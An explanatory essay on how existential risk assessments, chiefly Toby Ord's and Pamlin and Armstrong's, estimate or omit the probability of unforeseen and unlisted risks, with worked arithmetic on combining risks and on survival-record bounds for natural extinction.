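# Estimates of unforeseen and unlisted risks in existential risk assessments

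## What the residual category is and where it appears

An existential risk assessment lists the ways humanity could permanently lose its future, usually with a judgement of how likely each one is. No such list can be complete. The *residual category* is the probability that an assessment leaves for causes it does not name. Some authors give a number for it, some include it in a total without a separate figure, and many don't address it, although it makes up more than a quarter of the risk in the best-known assessment.

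That assessment comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, surveyed dangers from asteroids to artificial intelligence and gave his own estimate of the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Michael Aird, who compiled a public database of such estimates in the same year, records these figures (the percentages are conversions of Ord's odds):

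| Cause | Chance within 100 years | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | about 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| *Total natural risk* | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | about 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
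| "Naturally" arising pandemics | about 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | about 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | about 1 in 50 | 2% |
| *Total anthropogenic risk* | about 1 in 6 | 16.7% |
| *Total existential risk* | about 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Ord rates unforeseen anthropogenic (human-caused) risks as about 33 times as dangerous as either nuclear war or climate change, and other anthropogenic risks as about 20 times as dangerous. In a commentary, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird wrote that both figures surprised him next to the rest of the table, though he had no firm view that they were wrong. The two residual rows total 5.3 percent, compared with about 0.3 percent for all the separately listed risks other than AI and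 engineered pandemics.

### What the figures measure

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, as would an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. A war that killed billions and brought on a dark age would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Other assessments use different definitions. For example, a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk asked about human extinction and about disasters short of it, rather than about existential catastrophe in Ord's wider sense, so its extinction figures are not estimates of quite the same thing as Ord's.

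All of these numbers are *subjective probabilities*, meaning how confident a person is, on the available evidence, that something will happen. Observed frequencies are of little use for an event that has never occurred. Ord's 10 percent figure for AI, for example, is the product of two probabilities. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gave about a 50 percent chance that humans will create something more intelligent than themselves this century, and about a 20 percent chance that they will then lose control of the future to it. An estimate that multiplies conditional probabilities in this way is a *stepwise model*, and the causal path it follows is a *route*. Unforeseen risks have no steps to multiply, and Ord reaches his 1 in 30 mainly by reflecting on how many of today's dangers earlier generations would have missed.

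He writes in the caption to his table that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For unforeseen risks, that gives a range of about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, and the top of the range equals his estimate for AI. Aird thought even this range too confident for the subject, and suspected that a careful researcher might still be unsure of the order of magnitude after years of work. Events are unlikely to show who is right, because far too few existential catastrophes happen in a century for anyone to check a forecaster's record on them.

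### Unforeseen and unlisted dangers

According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord's "other" row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. These are *unlisted risks*, which people have described but which have no row of their own. An *unforeseen risk* is a danger that nobody has described at the time of the assessment. An author can study nanotechnology directly, but can assess an undescribed danger only through indirect evidence, such as the past rate of unpleasant surprises.

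Labels do not always match the distinction between unforeseen and unlisted risks. *12 Risks with infinite impact* (Pamlin, 2015), written with Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, includes "Unknown Consequences" as one of its twelve risks. The examples Vice picked from that chapter were a video game so addictive that people die rather than pause it, animals that experimenters have made smarter than humans, and deadly aliens. These are outlandish but hardly unknown. The report describes the category as an "amalgamation" of risks that each look extremely unlikely, so much of it is unlisted in the sense used here.

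Rows for named risks can also include unforeseen dangers. A notice of Ord's book in Professional Security quotes his worry that pressure on the global environment may have "some as yet unknown consequence that would threaten our survival". That possibility presumably falls under "other environmental damage" and may account for part of that row's 1 in 1,000. For the AI row, Aird could not tell whether Ord's 1 in 10 included the deliberate misuse of powerful AI or a slow slide into a future that AI systems control, both of which Ord discusses. If the estimate excludes them, they are unlisted risks with no clear place in the table. If it includes them and some are also covered by "other" or "unforeseen", the table counts those twice.

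Ord's row gives a single figure for two kinds of unforeseen risk. Some dangers may be possible today without anyone having noticed. Nuclear winter was one of these for nearly four decades. States had nuclear weapons from 1945, but scientists worked out only in the early 1980s that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests across the world. Other dangers depend on technology that nobody has invented, as nuclear weapons did before the discovery of fission in 1938. The first kind could strike this year, so it belongs in both one-year and hundred-year estimates, whereas the second adds nothing to next year's risk but may add a great deal to the risk in the 2090s. Researchers can look for overlooked effects of existing chemicals or weapons, but studying the present will reveal less about technology that does not yet exist.

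That row covers only human causes. It has no natural counterpart because Homo sapiens has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which already limits how high the total natural risk could be. If natural hazards had carried a 1 percent chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that this reasoning works without knowing what the hazards are, so it also covers undiscovered natural ones. He concluded that the natural risk is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. The argument assumes that natural risk has not been rising, and it applies more directly to extinction than to collapse or dystopia. No comparable argument is available for technologies that are only a few decades old or do not exist yet.

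### How separate risks combine

To see how much a residual figure matters, one has to combine it with the others. The arithmetic is easy if the risks are independent, meaning that whether one of them strikes makes no difference to the chance of another. Humanity comes through only by escaping all of them, so one multiplies the chances of escape and subtracts the result from 1:

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

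Ord puts the risk from AI at 0.1 and the risk from unforeseen causes at 0.033. The chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.967, or 0.87, which leaves a total risk of 13 percent. Adding the two risks gives 13.3 percent, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which both would occur. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* shows why this error is usually small. For two risks of equal size p, the combined risk is 2p − p², and p² is negligible when p is small. When p is a half, however, addition gives 100 percent, while the true figure is 75 percent. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, who study how separate existential risks combine, likewise accept that the counterintuitive effects of combining them make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

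Applied to every row of Ord's table, the formula gives 17.8 percent, reasonably close to the 1 in 6 he states. Removing the unforeseen row lowers the total to 15.0 percent, and removing "other" as well lowers it to 13.3 percent. The two residual rows therefore add about four and a half percentage points for someone who accepts the rest of Ord's judgements. This is only a guide to the size of the effect, because real risks are not independent (a great war might well lead to an engineered pandemic).

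The residual makes up a much larger share of total risk for a reader who thinks Ord exaggerates the named risks. James Fodor, in a 2020 review that Aird includes in his database, put the century's existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05 percent and the extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002 percent. Replacing Ord's figures with those two and keeping his other estimates lowers the total to 5.6 percent, with more than nine-tenths of it coming from the residual rows. This calculation is rough, since Fodor considered only one AI route and warned against taking his estimates very seriously. Still, it suggests that a sceptic about AI and pandemics must also examine the residual to form a view of total risk.

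### Four ways of treating the residual

An author can make the residual explicit by giving it a separate number. This is one form of *allowance*, the general term for an explicit number, sum or margin set aside for causes the assessment does not name. Ord's 1 in 30 is the prominent example. The figure usually quoted from Pamlin and Armstrong's report is 0.1 percent over a hundred years, about a thirtieth of Ord's, for a similar outcome, which is the end of human life or a collapse of civilisation without recovery. (Aird's database has 0.5 percent for the same entry, which looks like an error.) The two assessments are closer on how the residual compares with nuclear war. Pamlin and Armstrong put nuclear war at 0.005 percent, so their unknown consequences are 20 times as likely to end in disaster as nuclear war is, against 33 times for Ord.

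Alternatively, the residual can be a share of an estimated total. The assessor judges the overall risk directly, judges the named causes, and leaves a gap between the two, the *implied residual*. The 2008 conference survey allows the calculation. Its median answer for extinction before 2100 from all causes was 19 percent. The medians for particular causes were:

- superintelligent AI, 5 percent
- molecular nanotechnology weapons, 5 percent
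- wars, including civil wars, 4 percent
- the biggest engineered pandemic, 2 percent
- nuclear wars, 1 percent
- the biggest nanotechnology accident, 0.5 percent
- the biggest natural pandemic, 0.05 percent
- nuclear terrorism, 0.03 percent

If the risks are independent, these estimates combine to 16.4 percent. Solving 1 − (1 − 0.164)(1 − r) = 0.19 for the residual r gives about 3 percent. This is close to Ord's 1 in 30, but the match deserves little weight. "Wars" presumably includes nuclear wars, and counting those only once raises the residual to 4 percent. The median estimate of total risk also need not equal the total calculated from the median estimates of each risk. The survey lacked estimates for several risks in Ord's table, so the residual must cover unlisted risks as well as unforeseen ones.

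Leaving out the residual category is probably the most common treatment. In the formula, omitting a cause has the same effect as including a factor of (1 − 0), so adding up the named risks and calling the result a total assigns zero to everything else, whether or not the author believes it. Authors can also leave the residual out of later discussions after estimating it. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord looked back almost four years after the book at how the risks had changed, focusing on four of the biggest: climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Both residual rows in his own table have higher estimates than two of those four.

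Finally, an assessor can keep a margin for unlisted risks without assigning it a probability. Engineers use the term *completeness uncertainty* for the chance that a risk analysis has left out a failure that matters, and one response is to build in spare strength without specifying which failure it is for. On the website *Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that most of the coming century's risk may lie in speculative scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign a precise probability, and that a risk that is hard to quantify may still be large. This is a reason to take such dangers seriously even without precise figures. However, a margin without a probability cannot be added to other risk estimates, and it gives a planner no direct way to compare the unnamed dangers with the named ones.

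A single document can mix these treatments. *Extinction of the human species*, a review published by Cambridge University Press in 2025, covers the recognised causes and cites likelihood estimates where experts have offered them. It discusses unknown future technologies under the same heading as physics experiments, and says they "plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of human extinction". It gives published probabilities for a particle collider disaster, from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million, but none for unknown technologies. A reader who added up the review's figures would therefore count the risk from those technologies as zero.

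The same review later quotes two totals that leave room for unnamed causes, Ord's 1 in 6 and the 2008 survey's 19 percent. Its breakdown of Ord's figure mentions AI, engineered pandemics and "other anthropogenic risks", a phrase that covers the unforeseen risks Ord lists in a separate row. The review comes closest to allowing a margin for unforeseen risks in its practical advice. It argues that a civilisation that prevents or withstands the catastrophes it knows about will have more resources, better coordination and better foresight for any extinction-level threat it meets later.

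## The case for giving unforeseen risks their own number

Writers on human extinction discussed unforeseen dangers well before anyone gave them a probability. The philosopher John Leslie wrote in *The End of the World* (1996) that "we may well run a severe risk from something-we-know-not-what". He predicted only that it would be a nasty surprise, like the hole in the Antarctic ozone layer, and that technological progress would again be the cause. Manufacturers had sold the chemicals that caused the hole as safe refrigerants and propellants for decades before scientists found that they destroyed ozone.

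Bostrom also allowed for unforeseen risks in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He wrote that "we need a catch-all category" because it would be foolish to feel sure of having anticipated every significant danger, and future science "may very well reveal novel ways of destroying the world".

Both passages give reasons to think the category isn't empty, but a reader could accept them and still put the residual risk at one in a million or one in five. Numerical estimates came much later and are still rare. When Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard surveyed the published estimates of existential risk in 2018, they found only one source that dealt with unknown risks, the report by Pamlin and Armstrong.

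### Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1 percent

In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), each risk has two probabilities. One is for an "infinite impact", meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The other is for crossing the "infinite threshold", a disaster big enough to set off a chain of events that could bring down civilisation and later lead to an infinite impact. Here are all twelve, with the nearest row of Ord's table for comparison:

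| Risk | Crossing the threshold | Infinite impact | Ord's nearest row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | part of "other" (2%) |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |
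| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | no estimate | 0.1% |
| Global system collapse | no estimate | no estimate | none |
| Future bad global governance | no estimate | no estimate | part of "other" (2%) |

All the estimates cover a hundred years except the one for climate change. Apart from AI and unknown consequences, the risks with an estimate for infinite impact add up to about 0.035 percent. The estimate for unknown consequences is nearly three times that total.

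The argument for taking unforeseen risks seriously begins with the claim that "absurdity is not a useful guide to risk intensity". Most people would find it ridiculous to suggest that a super-pollutant might sterilise the human race, or that the Large Hadron Collider might have made a black hole that swallowed the Earth. But people in the past would have found many of today's accepted risks ridiculous too, and if that pattern continues, some real future dangers sound silly now.

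Expert reassurance doesn't settle the matter either. Here Pamlin and Armstrong rely on Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory could be wrong, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability therefore has two parts:

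P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world, but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure the physicists calculated. These numbers are only an illustration. Ord and colleagues used the published risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Several independent arguments for safety would be more reliable than one, because they would all have to fail.

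This reasoning shows why the probability shouldn't be negligible, but it doesn't produce the figure of 0.1 percent. Armstrong wrote the chapter containing this argument, and Pamlin wrote the rest of the report, including the later chapter with the estimates. Pamlin concedes there that no data exist for unknown risks and that the only probabilities available are experts' best guesses. The endnote for the figure cites only the 2008 conference survey. But that survey has no figure for unknown risks, and the residual it implies, about 3 percent, is thirty times the report's figure. The report doesn't explain how Pamlin got from 3 percent to 0.1 percent.

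The other argument, from history, is that unexpected events "happen over and over again" and that faster technological change and rising tensions will probably make them larger. This is some evidence for the 5 percent in the threshold column, but weaker evidence for the 0.1 percent, because none of those past surprises ended civilisation for good.

The chance that a threshold disaster ends in an infinite impact is about one in 50 for unknown consequences, one in 1,000 for nuclear war and one in 50,000 for pandemics. Pamlin's reason for the pandemic figure is that disease leaves infrastructure and ecosystems standing, which makes recovery easier. He gives no reason for the one in 50, and it is hard to see what the reason could be when nobody knows what the disaster is.

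Pamlin and Armstrong also mention using the Fermi paradox to estimate the number indirectly. The paradox is that no alien civilisation is visible even though intelligent life seems likely to have arisen elsewhere. One proposed explanation is that such civilisations destroy themselves before they spread through the galaxy. Evidence for this explanation would raise the estimated probability of self-destruction from every cause, including causes nobody has imagined. Pamlin and Armstrong call such methods very speculative, and nothing suggests that the 0.1 percent estimate depends on them.

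The report describes its numbers as "placeholder estimates" and says that some deserve "a large grain of salt" and that some could change by orders of magnitude. It publishes them anyway, on the grounds that decision-makers may be neglecting extreme risks partly because they have never seen any figures.

### Ord's 1 in 30

Ord had a similar motive. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a book about these dangers and describe them only in words. A "serious" risk might mean a one-in-a-million chance, which is enough to justify wearing a seat belt, or a far larger one. He didn't expect readers to feel compelled to accept his numbers, but he thought they would want to know them.

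In the same interview, Ord said his estimate for unforeseen risks, 1 in 30, wasn't lower because people had recognised so many of the largest risks only recently. Anyone asked 50 or 100 years ago to list the main dangers of the coming century would have struggled to name the ones that now look greatest (in the book he imagines scientists drawing up such a list in 1930). He said it wouldn't have been totally impossible, but there had been some attempts and "they didn't do that well".

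He concludes from this that the dangers people can already see should not get almost all of the probability. They still get about four-fifths of it in his table, since the 1 in 30 he gives to unforeseen risks is a fifth of the 1 in 6 total. By his own account, past forecasters would have missed much more than a fifth. His historical argument alone would therefore support a larger number for unforeseen risks, and he needs another reason to keep it at 1 in 30.

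Ord admitted that he had "less ability to defend in that direction". The interview offers several considerations, and they aren't equally good.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that unknown risks would probably be the main threat over a million years, but that known ones might well dominate in a period as short as a century. Ord thought that could be right. However, the people in his historical comparison were also looking a hundred years ahead, and they would still have missed most of what mattered.

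Ord suggested that there is "a decent chance we'll start getting our act together" within the century, and the risk from all causes would then begin to fall. This is a reason to estimate a lower total risk, but it lowers the unforeseen *share* only if unforeseen dangers tend to arrive later than AI and engineered pandemics, after institutions have improved. That timing is plausible for technologies nobody has invented yet, but the argument doesn't apply to an overlooked effect of something already in use.

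Robert Wiblin wondered whether the named risks already cover most of science, since AI covers computing, pandemics cover the life sciences and nuclear weapons cover physics. He may be partly right, but classifying a new biological danger under "engineered pandemics" doesn't make it less dangerous, and the estimate for that category has to be high enough to include it.

Earlier in the conversation, Koehler had raised the more general worry that Ord's view of uncertainty seems to lead to an "explosion of concern" about the unknown. Ord holds that uncertainty usually makes a possible catastrophe more worrying, since certainty that it could not kill everyone would be a comfort. But people are most uncertain about things they have never thought of. Ord agreed that something must limit the concern. He would worry much less about AI if he didn't have particular arguments for doing so, such as the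 part that intelligence played in giving humans control of their own future. There is no such argument for worrying about an unforeseen danger. This seems the best reason for keeping the estimate for unforeseen risks well below the 1 in 10 he gives AI, though it doesn't establish how far below.

### What the 1 in 30 allows for

Ord allows for an error of a factor of 3 in his estimates and also asks readers to treat them as showing the right order of magnitude. A reader commenting on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* noticed that these caveats are nearly the same. Rounding a number to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes it by at most a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Ord's figure for unforeseen risks, 1 in 30, is almost exactly halfway between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 on that scale, so a small revision could change which of the two is nearer.

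The number is also part of a total, 1 in 6, that includes Ord's expectation that humanity will respond to the dangers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his best guess would be about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly went on ignoring the dangers. He gave no such figure for unforeseen risks. Doubling their estimate in line with the total would make it 1 in 15, but that may be too large an increase. The response he described was mainly to AI and engineered pandemics. As those technologies mature, he expects that near misses and unmistakable signs of their power will alert people. People will have less time to respond to a danger that stays unrecognised until late, so the difference between the two forecasts should be smaller for unforeseen risks.

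Ord also dates a catastrophe to the moment when it can no longer be averted, which may come long before anyone dies. His 1 in 30 therefore includes slow disasters that become irreversible this century but do their damage in the next. This matters for unforeseen risks because their model case, the ozone hole, was a side effect that built up for years before anyone noticed it.

*The Precipice Revisited* concentrates on named dangers, and Toby Ord does not appear to have replaced his 2020 estimate elsewhere, so it is still the one to debate.

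The table below shows how the total risk changes with the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe, keeping Ord's other estimates fixed and treating all the risks as independent.

| Figure used for unforeseen risks | Chance | Total existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Row left out | 0% | 15.0% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate | 0.1% | 15.1% |
| Ord's estimate divided by 3 | 1.1% | 16.0% |
| Ord's estimate | 3.3% | 17.8% |
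| Ord's estimate multiplied by 3 | 10% | 23.5% |

If Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks is three times too high, correcting it lowers the total by less than two percentage points, but if it is three times too low, the total rises by nearly six. His AI estimate still matters more, because the same factor of 3 moves the total between 11.8 and 36.1 percent. Someone who accepts the rest of Ord's table and wants a better total should probably work on the AI estimate first, and might reasonably decide that the exact figure for unforeseen risks isn't worth a long argument, though it would be harder to justify ignoring the possibility that this figure is as high as 10 percent.

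### Why 0.1 percent and 3.3 percent are so far apart

Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks is 33 times Pamlin and Armstrong's, but most of that gap probably comes from their disagreement about existential risks in general, not unforeseen ones in particular.

The two tables give almost the same estimate for asteroids, where there are good data. Ord's estimates are higher on nearly all the rows that depend more on judgement: 20 times higher for nuclear war, 100 times for natural pandemics, and more than 300 times for both supervolcanoes and engineered pathogens. His estimate for climate change is 10 times higher, although it covers half as long a period. The factor of 33 between the estimates for unforeseen risks is not unusual by comparison. Whatever makes Ord more pessimistic in general seems to affect this estimate too, so a reader who has already chosen between the tables on nuclear war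 and pandemics has much of the basis for choosing between them on unforeseen risks.

Definitions account for some of the gap. The inescapable dystopias that Ord counts fit poorly under "infinite impact", and Pamlin and Armstrong put world dictatorship under bad governance, for which they have no estimate. But their category for unforeseen risks includes aliens and dangerous physics experiments, which Ord puts under "other". The gap would be even larger if he had included those in his unforeseen row.

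The chance of recovery may matter most to these estimates. Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of a civilisation-threatening disaster from unknown consequences at 5 percent, which is higher than Ord's 3.3 percent for unforeseen existential risk. But they expect humanity to avoid the worst outcome in 49 out of 50 such disasters. Someone who accepted their 5 percent would reach Ord's figure by assuming that two in three such disasters would be permanent. That is a very pessimistic view of recovery, and nothing suggests that Ord holds it. Still, the comparison shows how a modest-looking disagreement about what survivors could rebuild can lead to a large one about existential risk.

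Method could also explain much of the difference between the estimates. When Ord discussed AI with Wiblin and colleagues, he explained that he considers a broad range of possible values for the true risk and reports the average, which can be far above the typical value. For example, someone might think there is a 90 percent chance that the unforeseen risk is about 0.3 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is about 30 percent. The average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 30, or about 3.3 percent, the same as Ord's figure. If asked for the most likely value, the same person would say 0.3 percent, which is much closer to Pamlin and Armstrong's figure. Neither source gives enough detail to show whether this happened. The average is the right number for estimating the total risk.

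The date explains very little, because the estimates are only five years apart and their authors knew one another's work. The 2015 report cites Ord's paper on flawed arguments and lists him as a contributor.

### Leaving the row out

Neither 3.3 percent nor 0.1 percent looks solid. The main reason to include an estimate is that leaving unforeseen risks out of a total implicitly assigns them a probability of zero. Ord's table lists stellar explosions at one in a billion. Without a row for unforeseen risks, the table would imply that all the dangers nobody has thought of are together less likely than that.

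Leaving unforeseen risks out of an estimate in effect gives them a probability of zero, which hardly anyone believes is right. Someone who agrees with Leslie and Bostrom that such risks exist has accepted a probability above zero, and a rough guess should be closer to the truth than a figure they know is too low. A reader who thinks a guess of 1 in 30 is much too high can also replace it and see what changes, but may not notice that anything is missing if the table has no row for unforeseen risks.

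A separate estimate for unforeseen risks could also affect practical choices. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird suggested that if Ord's figures were roughly right, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, might put more emphasis on broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, relative to nuclear security and climate change. Broad work can help against dangers nobody has identified, and an estimate of zero for those dangers would leave out that part of its value. Aird added that the size of a risk is only one consideration, since it doesn't show how much anyone can do about it.

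The argument applies only to authors who claim to give a total. An author can avoid the implied zero by claiming only a lower bound, as Joe Carlsmith does in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises and describes the result as a lower bound because AI systems seeking power could cause a catastrophe without every premise being true. A lower bound can leave out possibilities its author thinks likely, but anyone who needs the total for a decision still has to estimate the missing part.

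## The case for estimating total risk and leaving the rest unnamed

An assessor can directly estimate how likely a catastrophe is from any cause, instead of adding up the risks on a list. This estimate covers dangers that nobody has described as well as familiar ones, and it counts a disaster that fits under two headings only once.

Evidence for the total is hard to find. There is good evidence about natural dangers, because humanity has lived with them for its whole history, but very little about the dangers humans create. Most of the available totals are people's judgements.

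### Natural dangers and the survival record

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the length of time that humans have survived to set a limit on the total rate of extinction from natural hazards. They considered listing the hazards and estimating each one, but a list might leave some out. As the first section showed, a 1 percent risk per century would have given humanity about two chances in a billion of lasting 2,000 centuries.

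Suppose that natural causes have a constant chance μ of ending humanity in any year. The chance of surviving for t years is then

P(survival for t years) = e^(−μt)

The higher the rate, the less likely a long record becomes. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors compare each possible rate with a tiny one, 1 in 100 million a year, at which humanity would almost certainly have lasted this long. They use two main cut-offs. A rate that makes the record only a tenth as likely as the tiny rate does can be ruled out with "modest confidence", and a rate that makes it a millionth as likely can be ruled out with "near certainty". These are the highest annual risks that pass each test:

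| Length of the record | Record a tenth as likely | Record a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (cautious age for *Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (age of a fossil from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century the risks are about a hundred times larger, so the first figure in the table becomes 1 in 870, or 0.11 percent, and the lowest becomes 1 in 8,700, close to the 1 in 10,000 that Ord gives for all natural risk. The cut-offs measure how well a rate fits the record, not the probability that the rate is correct, so someone with separate evidence for a high natural risk would have to weigh that evidence against the record.

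Like the simpler calculation, these limits cover undiscovered natural dangers. They also allow for a fall in natural risk since prehistory, which may well have happened because people are now numerous, widespread and technically capable.

### Whether the survivors are a biased sample

Anyone who estimates the extinction rate from how long our species has survived must belong to a species that lasted long enough to produce scientists, whatever the true rate is. Our long survival might therefore only reflect our ancestors' luck.

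Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection by adding a second event to the model, a species becoming able to study its own past. In the simplest version, this happens by chance, at a constant rate. The bias is small, even if the event would normally take billions of years. The limit of 1 in 87,000 a year rises to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 barely changes.

A high extinction rate affects *when* scientists appear as well as whether they do. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years but needs a million to develop science. Almost all such species die out first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, because hardly any survive much longer. Their scientists would look back on a much shorter history than our 200,000 years.

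This reply doesn't work if science takes a fixed time to develop. If no species could develop science in under 200,000 years, then every species with scientists would have a survival record at least that long, and we could learn nothing about the risk from that record. The same problem arises if developing science sooner is possible but extraordinarily unlikely.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid schedule implausible. If the extinction risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving for 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million, apparently by mistake). Someone who accepts that humanity was that lucky should also accept some chance that science could have arrived much sooner. Archaeological evidence also supports flexible timing. Art and advanced tools became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but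 they appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. So one step towards science could come 100,000 years earlier in one place than in another, though this doesn't show that the whole path could have been that much shorter.

Evidence from other species is more persuasive, because human scientists could exist whether or not those species survived. The paper's highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Even a generous count of mass extinctions comes to 18 in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. All of these rates are well below the limits based on the 200,000-year record.

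Volcanoes come closest to being an exception. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, which is more often than extinction could happen under most of the limits. But such eruptions don't usually threaten human survival. The largest of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people living in South Africa thrived before and after it.

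### Why the record doesn't reach new technology

The survival argument covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Applied to that period, the same method at the less strict cut-off rules out only extinction rates above about 3 percent a year, a rate that would mean a 94 percent chance of extinction within a century. A technology that nobody has invented has no record to apply the method to.

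Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis to illustrate how far human-caused risk might exceed the natural limits. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If just one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. The one in a thousand is an assumption, not an estimate, but the example shows that even a fairly optimistic view of nuclear war can put the risk above the natural limits.

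Some dangers are partly natural, such as a new disease that comes from animals and then spreads by air travel, which earlier humans didn't have. For natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of extinction, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 using the limit based on the survival of the whole genus. We can therefore still learn something about mixed cases from the survival record, since anyone who claims a high risk has to explain what people have changed.

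Some researchers have estimated the total risk from all causes using only humanity's age. Aird's database includes a 1993 estimate by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who gave a 95 percent chance that humanity would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in humanity's lifespan, so a species 200,000 years old has a chance of 100 in 200,100, or 0.05 percent, of ending in the next century. In 2016, Fergus Simpson used a version of the related Doomsday argument, which is based on the number of people born so far, to estimate a global catastrophic risk of 0.2 percent a year, or 18 percent a century. The two results differ by a factor of more than 300, although Simpson's may refer to a wider class of disasters than extinction. Neither calculation uses any information about weapons or laboratories. Humans have recently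 gained the means to destroy themselves, which is a good reason to doubt that this century is a random draw from the species' history.

### Asking people for the total

The remaining option is expert judgement. Several people have given a single figure for risk from all causes, and the figures in Aird's database vary widely. The philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk this century at 1 percent, while Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the chance of an existential disaster was at least 25 percent, without specifying a period. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent in July 2019, but the mean was 8 percent because a minority of users gave much higher answers. Asking for a total avoids the problem of an incomplete list, but it evidently doesn't produce agreement.

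Participants in the 2008 conference survey gave a median total of 19 percent, which implies a residual of 3 or 4 percent after subtracting the named causes. That subtraction may not be valid, because Aird notes that a later review by Simon Beard and colleagues describes the survey's questions about particular causes as having no time frame. He thinks the review is wrong about this but isn't certain. If it is right, those answers can't sensibly be subtracted from a total for risk by 2100.

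The largest exercise of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a couple of years. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers and gave prizes for good written explanations.

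In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that policy debates assume these risks are large enough to matter, but people rarely state the probability they start from. He wanted to put some starting estimates on record, even though the superforecasters and the experts might both be wrong.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, participants answered a separate question about total extinction risk, and the organisers did not calculate the total from the individual causes. A participant's total could therefore exceed the sum of their estimates for each cause, leaving a residual that a calculated total would not have.

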